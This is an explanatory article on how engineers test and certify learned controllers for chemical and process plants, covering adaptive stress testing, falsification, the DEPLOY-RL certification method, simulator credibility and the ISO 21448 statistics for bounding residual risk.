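Julian and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, using one camera image per second. In 400 random simulations, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centre line after 20 seconds. The search agent then altered the images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. With changes of 0.027 per pixel, it found no failure, but with changes of 0.028 it made the aircraft go more than 10 m off the centre line in 26 steps. With changes of 0.04 it needed only 11 steps, and this path was more likely than the 26-step path because it contained fewer disturbances.

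The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving, where deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search used before. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026) applied it to ships' systems.

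Multiplying the $p(a)$ treats a plant's disturbances as independent, but warm cooling water in one hour usually means warm water in the next. Suppose the water is above 28 °C in 1% of hours, and a hot hour follows another hot hour 90% of the time. The probability that six hours in a row are hot, counted from a random starting hour, is then about 0.6%. Treating the hours as independent gives one in a trillion, so the agent would avoid the heatwave that overloads the condenser. An engineer can correct this by making each hour's probabilities depend on the hour before.

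The distance term also matters because, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, an agent rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. Engineers usually prevent this with a hint such as the distance between car and pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an exploration algorithm, Go-Explore, and found failures in pedestrian crossings that other reinforcement learning methods missed. In a plant, the distance to any trip's numerical limit could serve as a hint, but the obvious choice can mislead. For example, a search guided only by reactor pressure might never have found the low drum level that stopped the plant in OperAItor's hydrogen vent scenario.

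### Falsification of a stated requirement

In falsification, an engineer writes a requirement and then uses automated search to look for any permitted input that causes a violation, which can be done without probabilities. Researchers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually", with time limits, to ordinary logic. A requirement might be that the reactor temperature always stays below 270 °C, or that the pressure returns to normal within 30 minutes of an alarm.

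A plain pass or fail would give the search no direction. The robustness score supplies one, because it is positive when a run meets the requirement, negative when it doesn't, and larger in size the further the run is from the dividing line. For the temperature requirement it is

$$\rho = \min_t \big(270 - T(t)\big).$$

A run that peaks at 262 °C scores 8 and one that peaks at 266 °C scores 4, so the search tries more inputs like those of the second run. A run that reaches 271 °C scores −1 and falsifies the requirement.

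*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) includes an early example from process equipment, a simulated steam condenser controlled by a neural network that was trained to imitate a conventional controller. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, a quarter of one per cent either side of normal, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The best possible score was therefore 0.25, in the middle of the pressure band. Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran each search 50 times with a limit of 60 seconds.

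| Search | Attempts that found a violation | Average number of simulations | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

Simulated annealing mostly moves to better points but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The gradient steps use linear approximations of the plant and controller to calculate which small change in steam flow would lower the score most. These steps were not enough without the wider annealing search. When run alone from three constant steam flows, they lowered the score to between 0.0002 and 0.0003 but never below zero.

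The violations were tiny, about 0.4% of the width of the pressure band, so the example provides little evidence about danger in a condenser. The example is useful because of the first two rows. An engineer who had run 600 random simulations and seen no violation would have had no reason to suspect one.

More recently, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a learned model of the tested system, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models as falsifiers.

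Theory limits how much a cleverer search can gain. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) proved a "no free lunch" theorem for testing. Under this theorem, methods that can reach the same conditions and differ only in how often they try each one need the same number of runs, averaged over every possible black-box system.

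That average includes systems with no regularity at all, in which a result at 20 °C gives no information about 21 °C. Real plants obey heat and mass balances, so neighbouring conditions usually give similar results, and the gradient steps on the condenser relied on this similarity. The theorem still matters in practice because a search gains its advantage from assumptions about the system, and retraining a controller can make those assumptions wrong. Weng and colleagues note that a testing strategy that is hard on one robot may be easy on another. It would be sensible to run several different searches, along with some random tests, on each new version of a controller.

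### How DEPLOY-RL decides whether to deploy

Before switching on a controller, a plant's owner needs to know whether it fails too often in the conditions expected at the plant. A list of failures doesn't answer that question, because almost any controller fails under some disturbance. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), presented at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, is one of the few attempts to answer it for trained controllers of continuous processes.

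They begin with what they call a deployment contract. It contains a probability distribution of stress conditions, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, the highest acceptable failure probability (5%), and a conventional controller to fall back on. The distribution is 70% normal operation and 30% stress. For a controller $\pi$ under stress conditions $x$, a simulation gives the score

$$f_\pi(x) = 1 - \Big(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\mathrm{rec}}}{H}\Big).$$

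Here $v$ is the rate at which the controller violates its limits, $t_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the time it takes to recover, and $H$ is the length of the run. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. In a 480-minute run, a controller that violates its limits 10% of the time, has a tail risk of 0.3 and takes 96 minutes to recover scores 1 − (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.82 and passes.

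The next step is to find the boundary where the score crosses 0.8. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) applies a simpler form of this idea to a car that reverses and spins round. The method refines a grid of tests wherever neighbouring points give different results, until it locates the boundary between adjacent levels. The full grid took 1,152 trials, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

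Jang and colleagues use a surrogate model instead of a grid. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score $\mu(x)$ at untested conditions and gives an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for each prediction. After 50 initial simulations, they choose each new one by maximising an acquisition function,

$$a(x) = -|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\, w(x).$$

The first term favours conditions near the boundary, and the second favours conditions where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the contract relative to a uniform distribution over the whole range, so the third term favours conditions that the plant is likely to meet.

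The third term can easily dominate. After scaling, the first lies between −1 and 0 and the second between 0 and 2, but the third can approach 10, because $w$ can reach 5 and $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. Late in the search, a rare upset with $w = 0.1$ scores about 2.2 if it lies exactly on the boundary and is as uncertain as possible, while a condition with $w = 2$ scores at least 2.8 even if it is far from the boundary and already well understood. Favouring common conditions suits an estimate of how often a controller will fail, but it makes the search poor at finding rare and severe upsets.

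A small neural network, the certifier, then reads a summary of the search and predicts the controller's risk $\hat p$. Because this prediction can be wrong, Jang and colleagues add a margin by conformal calibration, a method that sets an error margin from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. They trained about 500 other controllers, using 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting values, and tested each in fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. A controller that failed in more than 5% of them got the label $y = 1$, for unsafe, and the others got $y = 0$. The calibration error of each is

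$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p),$$

which is positive only when the certifier underestimated an unsafe controller. The margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so that about 90% of them are no larger.

| Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|
| $\hat p + q \le 5\%$ | Deploy the learned controller |
| $\hat p > 5\%$ | Reject it |
| Anything between | Abstain, and leave the conventional controller in charge |

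### Results on two simulated processes

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a company's digital twin of a paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, with 21 disturbances. Their main measure is the false-go rate, the share of deployed controllers that turn out to be unsafe. Coverage here means the share of controllers that get a definite decision, not test-set coverage.

| Method | False-go rate | Coverage | False-go rate at 85% coverage | Simulations in the search |
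|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Several neural networks that vote, with a gate | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing with a gate | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |

The gate is a rule that turns the search results into a decision. The rates in the table are averages over the two processes. DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate was 3.7% on the paper machine and 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman, just above the 5% in the paper's headline claim. Without the contract weighting, the average rose to 8.2%, and without the option to abstain, it rose to 16.4%.

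The comparison with adaptive stress testing is somewhat unfair, because that older method looks for the most likely failure and was not designed to estimate how often a controller fails. The result therefore gives no reason to think that DEPLOY-RL would find more upsets. The saving in simulations is also smaller than it looks, because the 152 runs cover only the boundary search for one controller. Calibration takes 250,000 further runs if each of the 500 calibration controllers needs 500 labelled scenarios, the number at which Jang and colleagues consider the noise small. A plant would have to repeat the calibration for each new process, but not for each new controller.

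The method is sensitive to errors in the contract. The false-go rate rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues don't explain what a 30% difference means in physical terms, so an engineer can't easily tell whether a warmer river or a new feed supplier would cause a difference that large.

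### What the certificate covers

"Unsafe" has an unusual meaning in these results. On the paper machine, the limits require the paper's weight per square metre to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. Paper outside them is a poor product but not a hazard. The weighted score would also be a poor guide to real hazards. Five minutes beyond a dangerous pressure limit in a 480-minute run would add only 0.005 to the score through the violation term, and a quick recovery would keep the last term low. It is unclear how much the tail term would add, because Jang and colleagues don't define the quantity it averages. A process with hazardous limits would need a separate requirement for each, as in falsification, so that good performance elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

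The fallback isn't safe by this measure either. It is robust model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the process and leaves a margin for the model's errors. On its own, it had a false-go rate of 11.2%, compared with 22.3% for ordinary PID control. Abstaining may still be sensible, because operators know how these controllers behave, but the study doesn't show that doing so makes the process safer.

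The theorem in the paper guarantees less than the 4.4% suggests. If the calibration assumptions hold, it states that

$$P(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 10\%,$$

where the probability covers all controllers that go through the procedure. The false-go rate is the share of unsafe controllers among those deployed. Suppose 100 controllers go through, the method deploys 40 of them, and 10 of the 40 are unsafe. The theorem holds, yet the false-go rate is 25%. The 4.4% is thus an experimental result, and nothing in the theorem prevents a much higher rate elsewhere. Coverage doesn't help to convert one figure into the other because it counts rejections as well as deployments. A method that rejected every controller would have 100% coverage.

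The margin $q$ can also be too large for the method to deploy anything. A safe controller always has a calibration error of 0, and an unsafe one has an error of $1 - \hat p$. If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe, the 451st smallest error is 0, so $q$ is 0 and the method never abstains. If 50 or more are unsafe, $q$ equals 1 minus the 50th lowest prediction among them. The method can deploy a controller only if $q \le 0.05$, so that prediction has to be at least 0.95.

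This is a problem if $\hat p$ is an accurate estimate of the failure rate. A controller that fails in 8% of scenarios is unsafe, so a perfect estimate of 0.08 gives it a calibration error of 0.92. With 50 such controllers in the calibration set, $q$ would be at least 0.92 and the method could never deploy a controller. The rule works only if the certifier gives almost all unsafe controllers a value close to 1. But $\hat p$ would then be a degree of confidence that the controller is unsafe, which shouldn't be compared with a 5% limit on failures.

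In the experiments, the method deployed some controllers and abstained on 11.4%. If Jang and colleagues followed the rule as written, $q$ must have been above 0 and no more than 0.05, but they don't report it. A value in that range is possible with a certifier that separates good controllers from bad ones very well, but a slightly worse certifier could leave the method unable to deploy anything.

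The guarantee also assumes that the controller under test comes from the same pool as the calibration controllers. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as a violation of this assumption, and a plant's engineers would normally introduce it. If they train 30 controllers and submit the one with the best simulated results, it may be the one that best exploits an error in the simulator.

Finally, the surrogate can handle only about 5 to 10 stress dimensions. The paper machine needed three: noise, delay and drift. The learned controller described earlier, for a reactor and column, has eight conditions in its domain, and two faults, each with a starting time, size and duration, would add six more. The surrogate also assumes that the score changes continuously, but some conditions are discrete, such as whether a spare pump starts. An engineer could run a separate search for each combination of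 faults, but would then have to choose the combinations from a list again.

### From the simulator to the plant

All of these searches test the controller in a simulator, so some of the failures they find may come from errors in the simulator. An engineer can check a failure the search found, for example by calculating whether the heat balance allows it, but has no similar check for failures the simulator can't produce.

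Xu and Tran (2025) give a small example in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, using a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. They trained one controller on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified model that left out friction. Both balanced the pendulum in simulation, but the second failed on the real equipment. Testing the second controller in the detailed simulator gave little warning of this, because it still balanced the pendulum and the cart swung only slightly past its 0.2 m limit.

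Driving regulators have responded with rules on the credibility of simulators. The European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex in 2022, require manufacturers to show what a simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code is correct, what training its users need and whether it suits the ODD. Manufacturers must compare its results with real measurements in scenarios that cover as much of the ODD as possible. They must also estimate how uncertainty in the data and the model affects the results, and add safety margins that reflect this uncertainty. The assessment defines an envelope, the range of uses for which the simulator counts as evidence. The authority may also run its own physical tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026.

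The 2022 text sets no numerical threshold for how closely simulation and reality must agree; the manufacturer chooses one and justifies it. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written for the simulation supplier rFpro, says the draft UN rules also set no required accuracy and call for a level of quality in proportion to the risk. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, added a duty to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* also covers simulator credibility, so authorities may get more definite criteria.

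A plant owner could adopt most of this procedure but would find it harder to compare the simulator with reality. A car maker can stage a cut-in on a test track and check whether the simulator predicts the same braking. Few plant owners would cut off a condenser's cooling to check a simulation. Jang and colleagues compared their digital twin with production records they had held back, checking the spread of the readings, their variation over time and the response to step changes. These checks are useful, but a search for failures drives the simulator towards conditions with few or no records.

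*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, October 2026) offers some evidence on how well simulated results carry over to real equipment. Blakely compared 11 anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag unusual readings, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on data from a real test facility in which liquid sodium carries heat. Blakely trained each detector on normal data from the process it was tested on and allowed false alarms on 0.1% of readings, or about three a day for a detector that runs every 30 seconds.

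The detection rates in the simulator did not carry over to the real facility. For three of the seven disturbances common to both processes, the best neural network detector flagged between 79% and 100% of the disturbed readings in the simulator, but at the facility it flagged no more than 12% for any of the seven. The best classical statistical detector was more consistent. It flagged 100% for six disturbances in the simulator and for five of those six at the facility, but only 6% for the sixth.

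The ranking of the detectors carried over in part. Its correlation between the two processes was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. Blakely describes the association as positive but not significant. The study doesn't show that simulation itself explains the lower rates, because the two processes also differ in their equipment. But Blakely cites an earlier benchmark of 30 methods that also found much lower scores on two pilot plants than are commonly published for Tennessee Eastman.

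The comparison with DEPLOY-RL is loose because detectors only read signals, while a controller's actions feed back into the process. It still suggests giving more weight to the order of the methods in the results table than to the 4.4%. It also suggests that a monitor meant to detect when a plant has left its controller's domain may miss most of what happens at the plant, even if it has an excellent record in a simulator.

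Jang and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the digital twin, recalibrating it regularly and first running the controller in shadow mode, in which it receives live readings and computes its actions while the existing controller keeps control. Engineers can then spot a strange decision in real conditions at no risk to the plant, but they still need the simulator to find out where that decision would have taken the process, because the process follows the existing controller.

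## Can a plant bound the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, as ISO 21448 asks?

An automated search can find failures only in conditions its simulator can produce. A plant's owner also has to consider upsets missing from the simulator because nobody thought of them. Car developers have the same problem, and the standard ISO 21448 requires them to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and then demonstrate that the risk from the ones they missed is acceptably low. A plant could copy the search fairly easily, but the demonstration is much harder because it depends on long operation without harm, and a single plant builds up operating time very slowly.

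### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from a system that works as its developers built it. Harm from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error, falls under an older car standard, ISO 26262.

ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's short range. The weakness does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. The functional insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a car.

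A learned controller can have such a weakness even when every part of the plant works. Suppose it controls the cooling of a stirred reactor at 80 °C, and its developers trained it on records from May to September, when the river water used for cooling was at about 20 °C. In January the water is at 4 °C. At a given flow, the water removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between it and the reactor, which has grown from 60 to 76 °C, so each valve opening now removes 27% more heat than in training. The controller overcools the reactor, which slows the reaction, and unreacted material accumulates as feed keeps flowing in. When the reactor warms up again, this material can react all at once and release heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

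A check for faults would find none in the thermometer, the valve or the computer. The functional insufficiency is a valve response that suits only warm water, and the triggering condition is cold water. If the specification lists water temperatures from 2 to 25 °C, the controller's performance falls short of it. If it gives no water temperature, the specification itself is insufficient, and testing the controller against it would not reveal the problem.

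### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The entries in this table come from the reactor example.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: normal operation in summer | Area 2: water at 4 °C, after someone has discovered the overcooling |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untried feed blend that the controller would handle well | Area 3: water at 4 °C, before anyone has discovered the overcooling |

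*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps. Developers specify the system, identify its hazards and set a limit for the remaining risk, called the acceptance criterion. They then search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use and repeat the steps. For the reactor, they could retrain the controller on winter data or switch to an ordinary PID loop whenever the water is below 15 °C. If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1.

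Developers next test the known hazardous scenarios, then run tests meant to encounter unknown ones, such as long drives on public roads. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers have to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly but use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

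They also stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. Suppose a plant's engineers discover 50 upsets that each occur once in 10,000 years, for a total of 0.005 events a year. One undiscovered upset that occurs every 20 years would add ten times as many. A long list of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that little risk remains.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that ISO 21448 presumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deploying the system. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, think this is impractical in what they call an open environment, where the number of possible scenarios is unlimited. In a closed environment, developers can specify every scenario in advance.

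A plant lies between the two. Its pipes and valves are on a drawing, and heat and mass balances rule out many events. But suppliers change the feed, contractors leave valves in the wrong position, and equipment corrodes. A plant's specification can therefore be more complete than one for city traffic, but it can't cover everything.

### The method applied to a predictive controller

In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) applied ISO 21448 to model predictive control, which many process plants already use and which DEPLOY-RL has as its fallback. Their controller plans a car's path on German motorways 6 seconds ahead. The table lists some of the weaknesses they found, with a possible plant equivalent for each in the right-hand column.

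| Functional insufficiency | Triggering condition on the road | Possible equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| The plan doesn't reach far enough ahead | Stationary traffic just beyond the 6 seconds | A tank that will overflow in 40 minutes, with a controller that plans 30 minutes ahead |
| The simplified model no longer fits | A very uneven load in the car | Deposits that reduce heat transfer |
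| No plan satisfies all the limits | A driver on the wrong side of the motorway | A full feed rate with cooling water too warm for the condenser |
| The calculation takes too long | An object that falls from a bridge | Several pumps that stop at once |
| The planner and the controller beneath it cause oscillations | A gust of side wind on a bridge | Setpoint changes that make the PID loops swing |

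Some of these weaknesses are easy to correct once found. For example, a faster car that cuts in may briefly violate the required safety distance and leave the planner without a permitted path, even though the gap is growing. Conrad and Schildbach suggest relaxing the distance limit when the car ahead is faster. The numerical solver may also fail to find a path when a safe one exists, but they know of no specific triggering condition for this weakness. Developers can therefore know about a functional insufficiency and still have no scenario in which to test it.

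The analysis would be harder for a neural network. Engineers choose a predictive controller's planning horizon, model and limits, so a reviewer can examine each of them. A neural network has no such list, so a reviewer would have to look for gaps in its training data or odd behaviour in tests.

### Would the standard's scope include a plant?

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so a plant could only borrow it. The standard also excludes hazards related to fire, smoke, heat, toxicity, flammability, reactivity and the release of energy, unless the intended function of the electronics directly causes them. These hazards are the main ways a chemical plant can injure people. A fire after a corroded pipe leaks would be out of scope. The overheated reactor probably falls under the exception because the controller's valve movements led to it, although one could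 argue that the accumulated material makes the cause indirect.

ISO did not intend ISO 21448 for existing functions with well-established and trusted validation methods, such as airbags. Conventional PID loops and pressure trips in a plant also have such methods, but a learned controller does not. A plant could therefore reasonably apply the standard's method to the learned part and keep its established methods for the rest.

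Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. The edition was a working draft on 3 July 2026. ISO had not changed the scope description by then, but the scope could still change at this early stage.

ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* would extend the concept beyond road vehicles to automated earth-moving machines, including existing systems adapted to a new operational design domain. The draft excludes machines that keep learning in service. It also has much the same exclusion for fire and toxicity as ISO 21448. A version for chemical plants would have to drop the fire and toxicity exclusion, since those hazards are the main reason for wanting one.

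### From tolerable harm to test hours

To turn an acceptance criterion into a length of test, developers first work out how often the system may behave hazardously. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula

$$A_H = R_{HB} \cdot P(E \mid HB) \cdot P(C \mid E) \cdot P(S \mid C).$$

Here $A_H$ is the tolerable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs where it could do harm, that neither people nor equipment then regains control, and that the resulting harm is severe. Hess and colleagues apply the same formula to data-driven controllers in general.

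Suppose the reactor's owner tolerates one severe accident in 10,000 years, so $A_H$ is 0.0001 a year. Enough unreacted material accumulates to overheat the reactor in 20% of overcooling episodes. Operators and automatic protection fail to stop the overheating in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting accidents are severe. The permitted rate of overcooling is then

$$R_{HB} = \frac{0.0001}{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.01 \text{ a year},$$

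or once in 100 years. Independent protection layers can raise the permitted rate much further if engineers can justify the credit they claim for them.

The next step is to find how long the controller must run without overcooling the reactor. If episodes occur independently and at a constant rate $R$, the probability of seeing none in a time $\tau$ is $e^{-R\tau}$. For a controller exactly at the permitted rate, this probability should be no more than a small value $\alpha$, which gives

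$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{R_{HB}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the test takes 300 years, or 2.6 million hours, without an episode of overcooling. Conversely, after a time $T$ without failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/T$. The same reasoning, applied to separate runs instead of continuous time, gives the 299 runs required of the walking robots.

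A good controller can easily fail such a test. One that overcools the reactor half as often as permitted still has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 300 years. If the developers decide in advance to allow one episode, the test takes 474 years. But they can't extend a test after it has failed, because that would give a bad controller another chance to pass by luck.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%. That level would shorten the reactor's test to 111 years, while 99% would lengthen it to about 460. They consider a lower confidence level without good justification a serious threat to the result.

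Errors in the three probabilities also affect the result. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that developers must account for any dependence between a triggering condition and the situations in which harm can occur. Frost could create such a dependence in a plant because it chills the river and can also freeze the narrow pipes that connect pressure gauges to the reactor. Operators may then lose control more often when the controller is overcooling. If the operators and the protection both fail in 40% of cases instead of 10%, the permitted rate drops to once in 400 years and the test grows to 1,200 years.

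### Miles and plant-years

Kalra and Paddock of RAND made the best-known calculation of this kind for cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). US crashes killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

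A large fleet can reach that distance much sooner because its cars can run the same software, so their miles can be added together. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, which is still short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Driving that far without any deaths would only put the death rate below 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate for human drivers. Strictly, the count also restarts with each software update.

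Directly demonstrating that a plant has no more than one severe accident in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years of operation. That is about 263 million hours, 24 times as many as Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need at 25 miles an hour. A hundred plants with identical controllers would take 300 years, but controllers are seldom identical because each plant has its own equipment, feeds and tuning.

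Automated driving also has a better benchmark, the human accident rate, which is well known because national statistics cover so many miles. Developers can aim to improve on it. If a plant has operated for 20 years without a severe accident, its operators can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.15 a year, or about one accident in 7 years. Even a true claim that a new controller is as safe as the old one would therefore give little assurance.

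Simulated years contain only the upsets somebody programmed, at frequencies somebody chose. Computing time is not the obstacle, because if a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the plant, 1,000 computers could simulate 30,000 years in 11 days.

The car industry hasn't solved this problem either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing for level 3 systems, where a person must be ready to take over, as for today's level 2 assistance. But they say the usual calculation would give an infeasible target for higher levels of automation. A plant that copied the car industry's practice would therefore not obtain the statistical demonstration the formula requires.

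### Ten ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of road driving, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They considered one hazardous behaviour, braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision.

| Approach | How it could save driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Split up the harm | Uses the formula with three probabilities | The probabilities may depend on each other |
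| Split up the hazardous behaviour | Measures a trigger and the response to it separately | The response may change with the system |
| Use redundancy | Tests independent channels against looser targets | The channels may share a weakness |
| Require less certainty | Lowers the confidence level or safety factor | Hard to justify |
| Test sequentially | Evaluates the data as they arrive | Seldom shortens a test without failures |
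| Use Bayesian statistics | Includes knowledge from earlier systems | No agreed way to put that knowledge into numbers |
| Choose demanding routes | Encounters critical events more often | No demonstrated way to correct the results for ordinary driving |
| Analyse extreme values | Extrapolates from near misses | Sensitive to the way developers measure a near miss |
| Reuse recorded drives | Tests new software on old data | New sensors would have recorded something different |
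| Test chosen scenarios | Replaces miles with scenarios | No agreed coverage threshold |

They found none that was both broadly accepted and fully developed, and none that could entirely replace road driving. Reusing recordings would be even harder for a process controller, because its actions change later readings.

Some of the reductions in test time come from the statistical method rather than from new evidence about the controller. One common Bayesian method uses Jeffreys' prior, a standard assumption that favours low failure rates. For the reactor, it would shorten the test from 300 years to 192. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a prior that treats all rates alike, which brings the test back to 300 years. Sequential testing, at 99% confidence, can pass a controller sooner than the ordinary test only if developers accept a chance of more than 92% of rejecting a controller as good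 as the one they hope for.

A plant can reduce the operating time needed much further by separately estimating the rate of a trigger and the probability of a hazardous response to it. Multiplying the two gives the rate of hazardous behaviour. Suppose overcooling happens only when melting snow suddenly chills the river, and the plant's records show five of these chills in 20 years. Their true rate is then below 0.58 a year, with 97.5% confidence. To keep overcooling below 0.01 a year, the controller may overcool in at most 1.7% of them. Showing this with 97.5% confidence would take 214 independent simulated chills without overcooling. The combined confidence is at least 95%, so an archive search and 214 simulator runs could replace 300 years of operation, provided the simulator is accurate.

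However, this works only for a trigger that someone has identified. If a contaminated feed can also cause overcooling and nobody has thought of it, all 214 runs may succeed even though the total rate is too high. The method is therefore very useful for scenarios in area 2 but can't bound the risk from those in area 3.

Hess and colleagues also think exhaustive testing is impractical, and argue for a safety filter, a separate program that monitors the state of the process and intervenes only when necessary to keep it within a set of states that engineers have proved safe. The filter could limit the damage from an unknown trigger, because its intervention doesn't depend on why the controller acted badly. But the proof relies on a model of the process, so the filter could also fail during an upset that the model leaves out.

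### Near misses

Accidents are too rare to count at a single plant, but near misses are more common. Extreme value analysis fits a statistical distribution to the highest readings and estimates how often readings would exceed a limit. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies by Åsljung and others that applied it to how close cars came to colliding in ordinary driving. The predictions agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a conventional test, but they depended strongly on how closeness was measured.

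In a plant, engineers could record every peak in reactor temperature above, say, 85 °C. Suppose there are 40 such peaks a year, they exceed 85 °C by an average of 3 °C, and their heights follow an exponential distribution. The expected number of peaks above a dangerous 105 °C is then

$$40 \times e^{-20/3} \approx 0.05 \text{ a year},$$

or one in 20 years. If the average excess is 2.5 °C instead, the estimate becomes one in 75 years. Half a degree therefore changes the answer almost fourfold, and a year with only 40 peaks can't determine the average much more precisely than that.

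The extrapolation also assumes that the process behaves the same way at 105 °C as at 87 °C. This may be false in a reactor that gives off heat, because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter and can begin to produce heat faster than the cooling removes it. The real risk could then be much greater than the extrapolated estimate. Near misses are still valuable as a warning. If a plant's peaks grow from 3 °C to 5 °C above the threshold, the problem is worth investigating even if no one trusts the estimate for 105 °C.

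Near misses can also give an idea of how many types of upset are missing from a list. A classical estimate, the Good–Turing formula, puts the probability that the next event will be of a new type at roughly

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded events and $n_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a plant has recorded 200 upsets in 8 years and 12 types occurred only once, the next upset has about a 6% chance of being new. At 25 upsets a year, that means 1 or 2 new types annually. The formula can't tell how dangerous they will be, and it treats upsets as independent, which plant data often are not.

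The result also depends on what counts as a new type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), a paper on deciding when an AI system is safe to release, defines a failure as new if the measures already in place against earlier failures would not handle it. Under this definition, a blocked filter and a tripped pump would count as one type if the same response to low flow handles both. A case of low flow for which this response does not work would be a new type, even though the symptom is familiar.

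### What plants could pool

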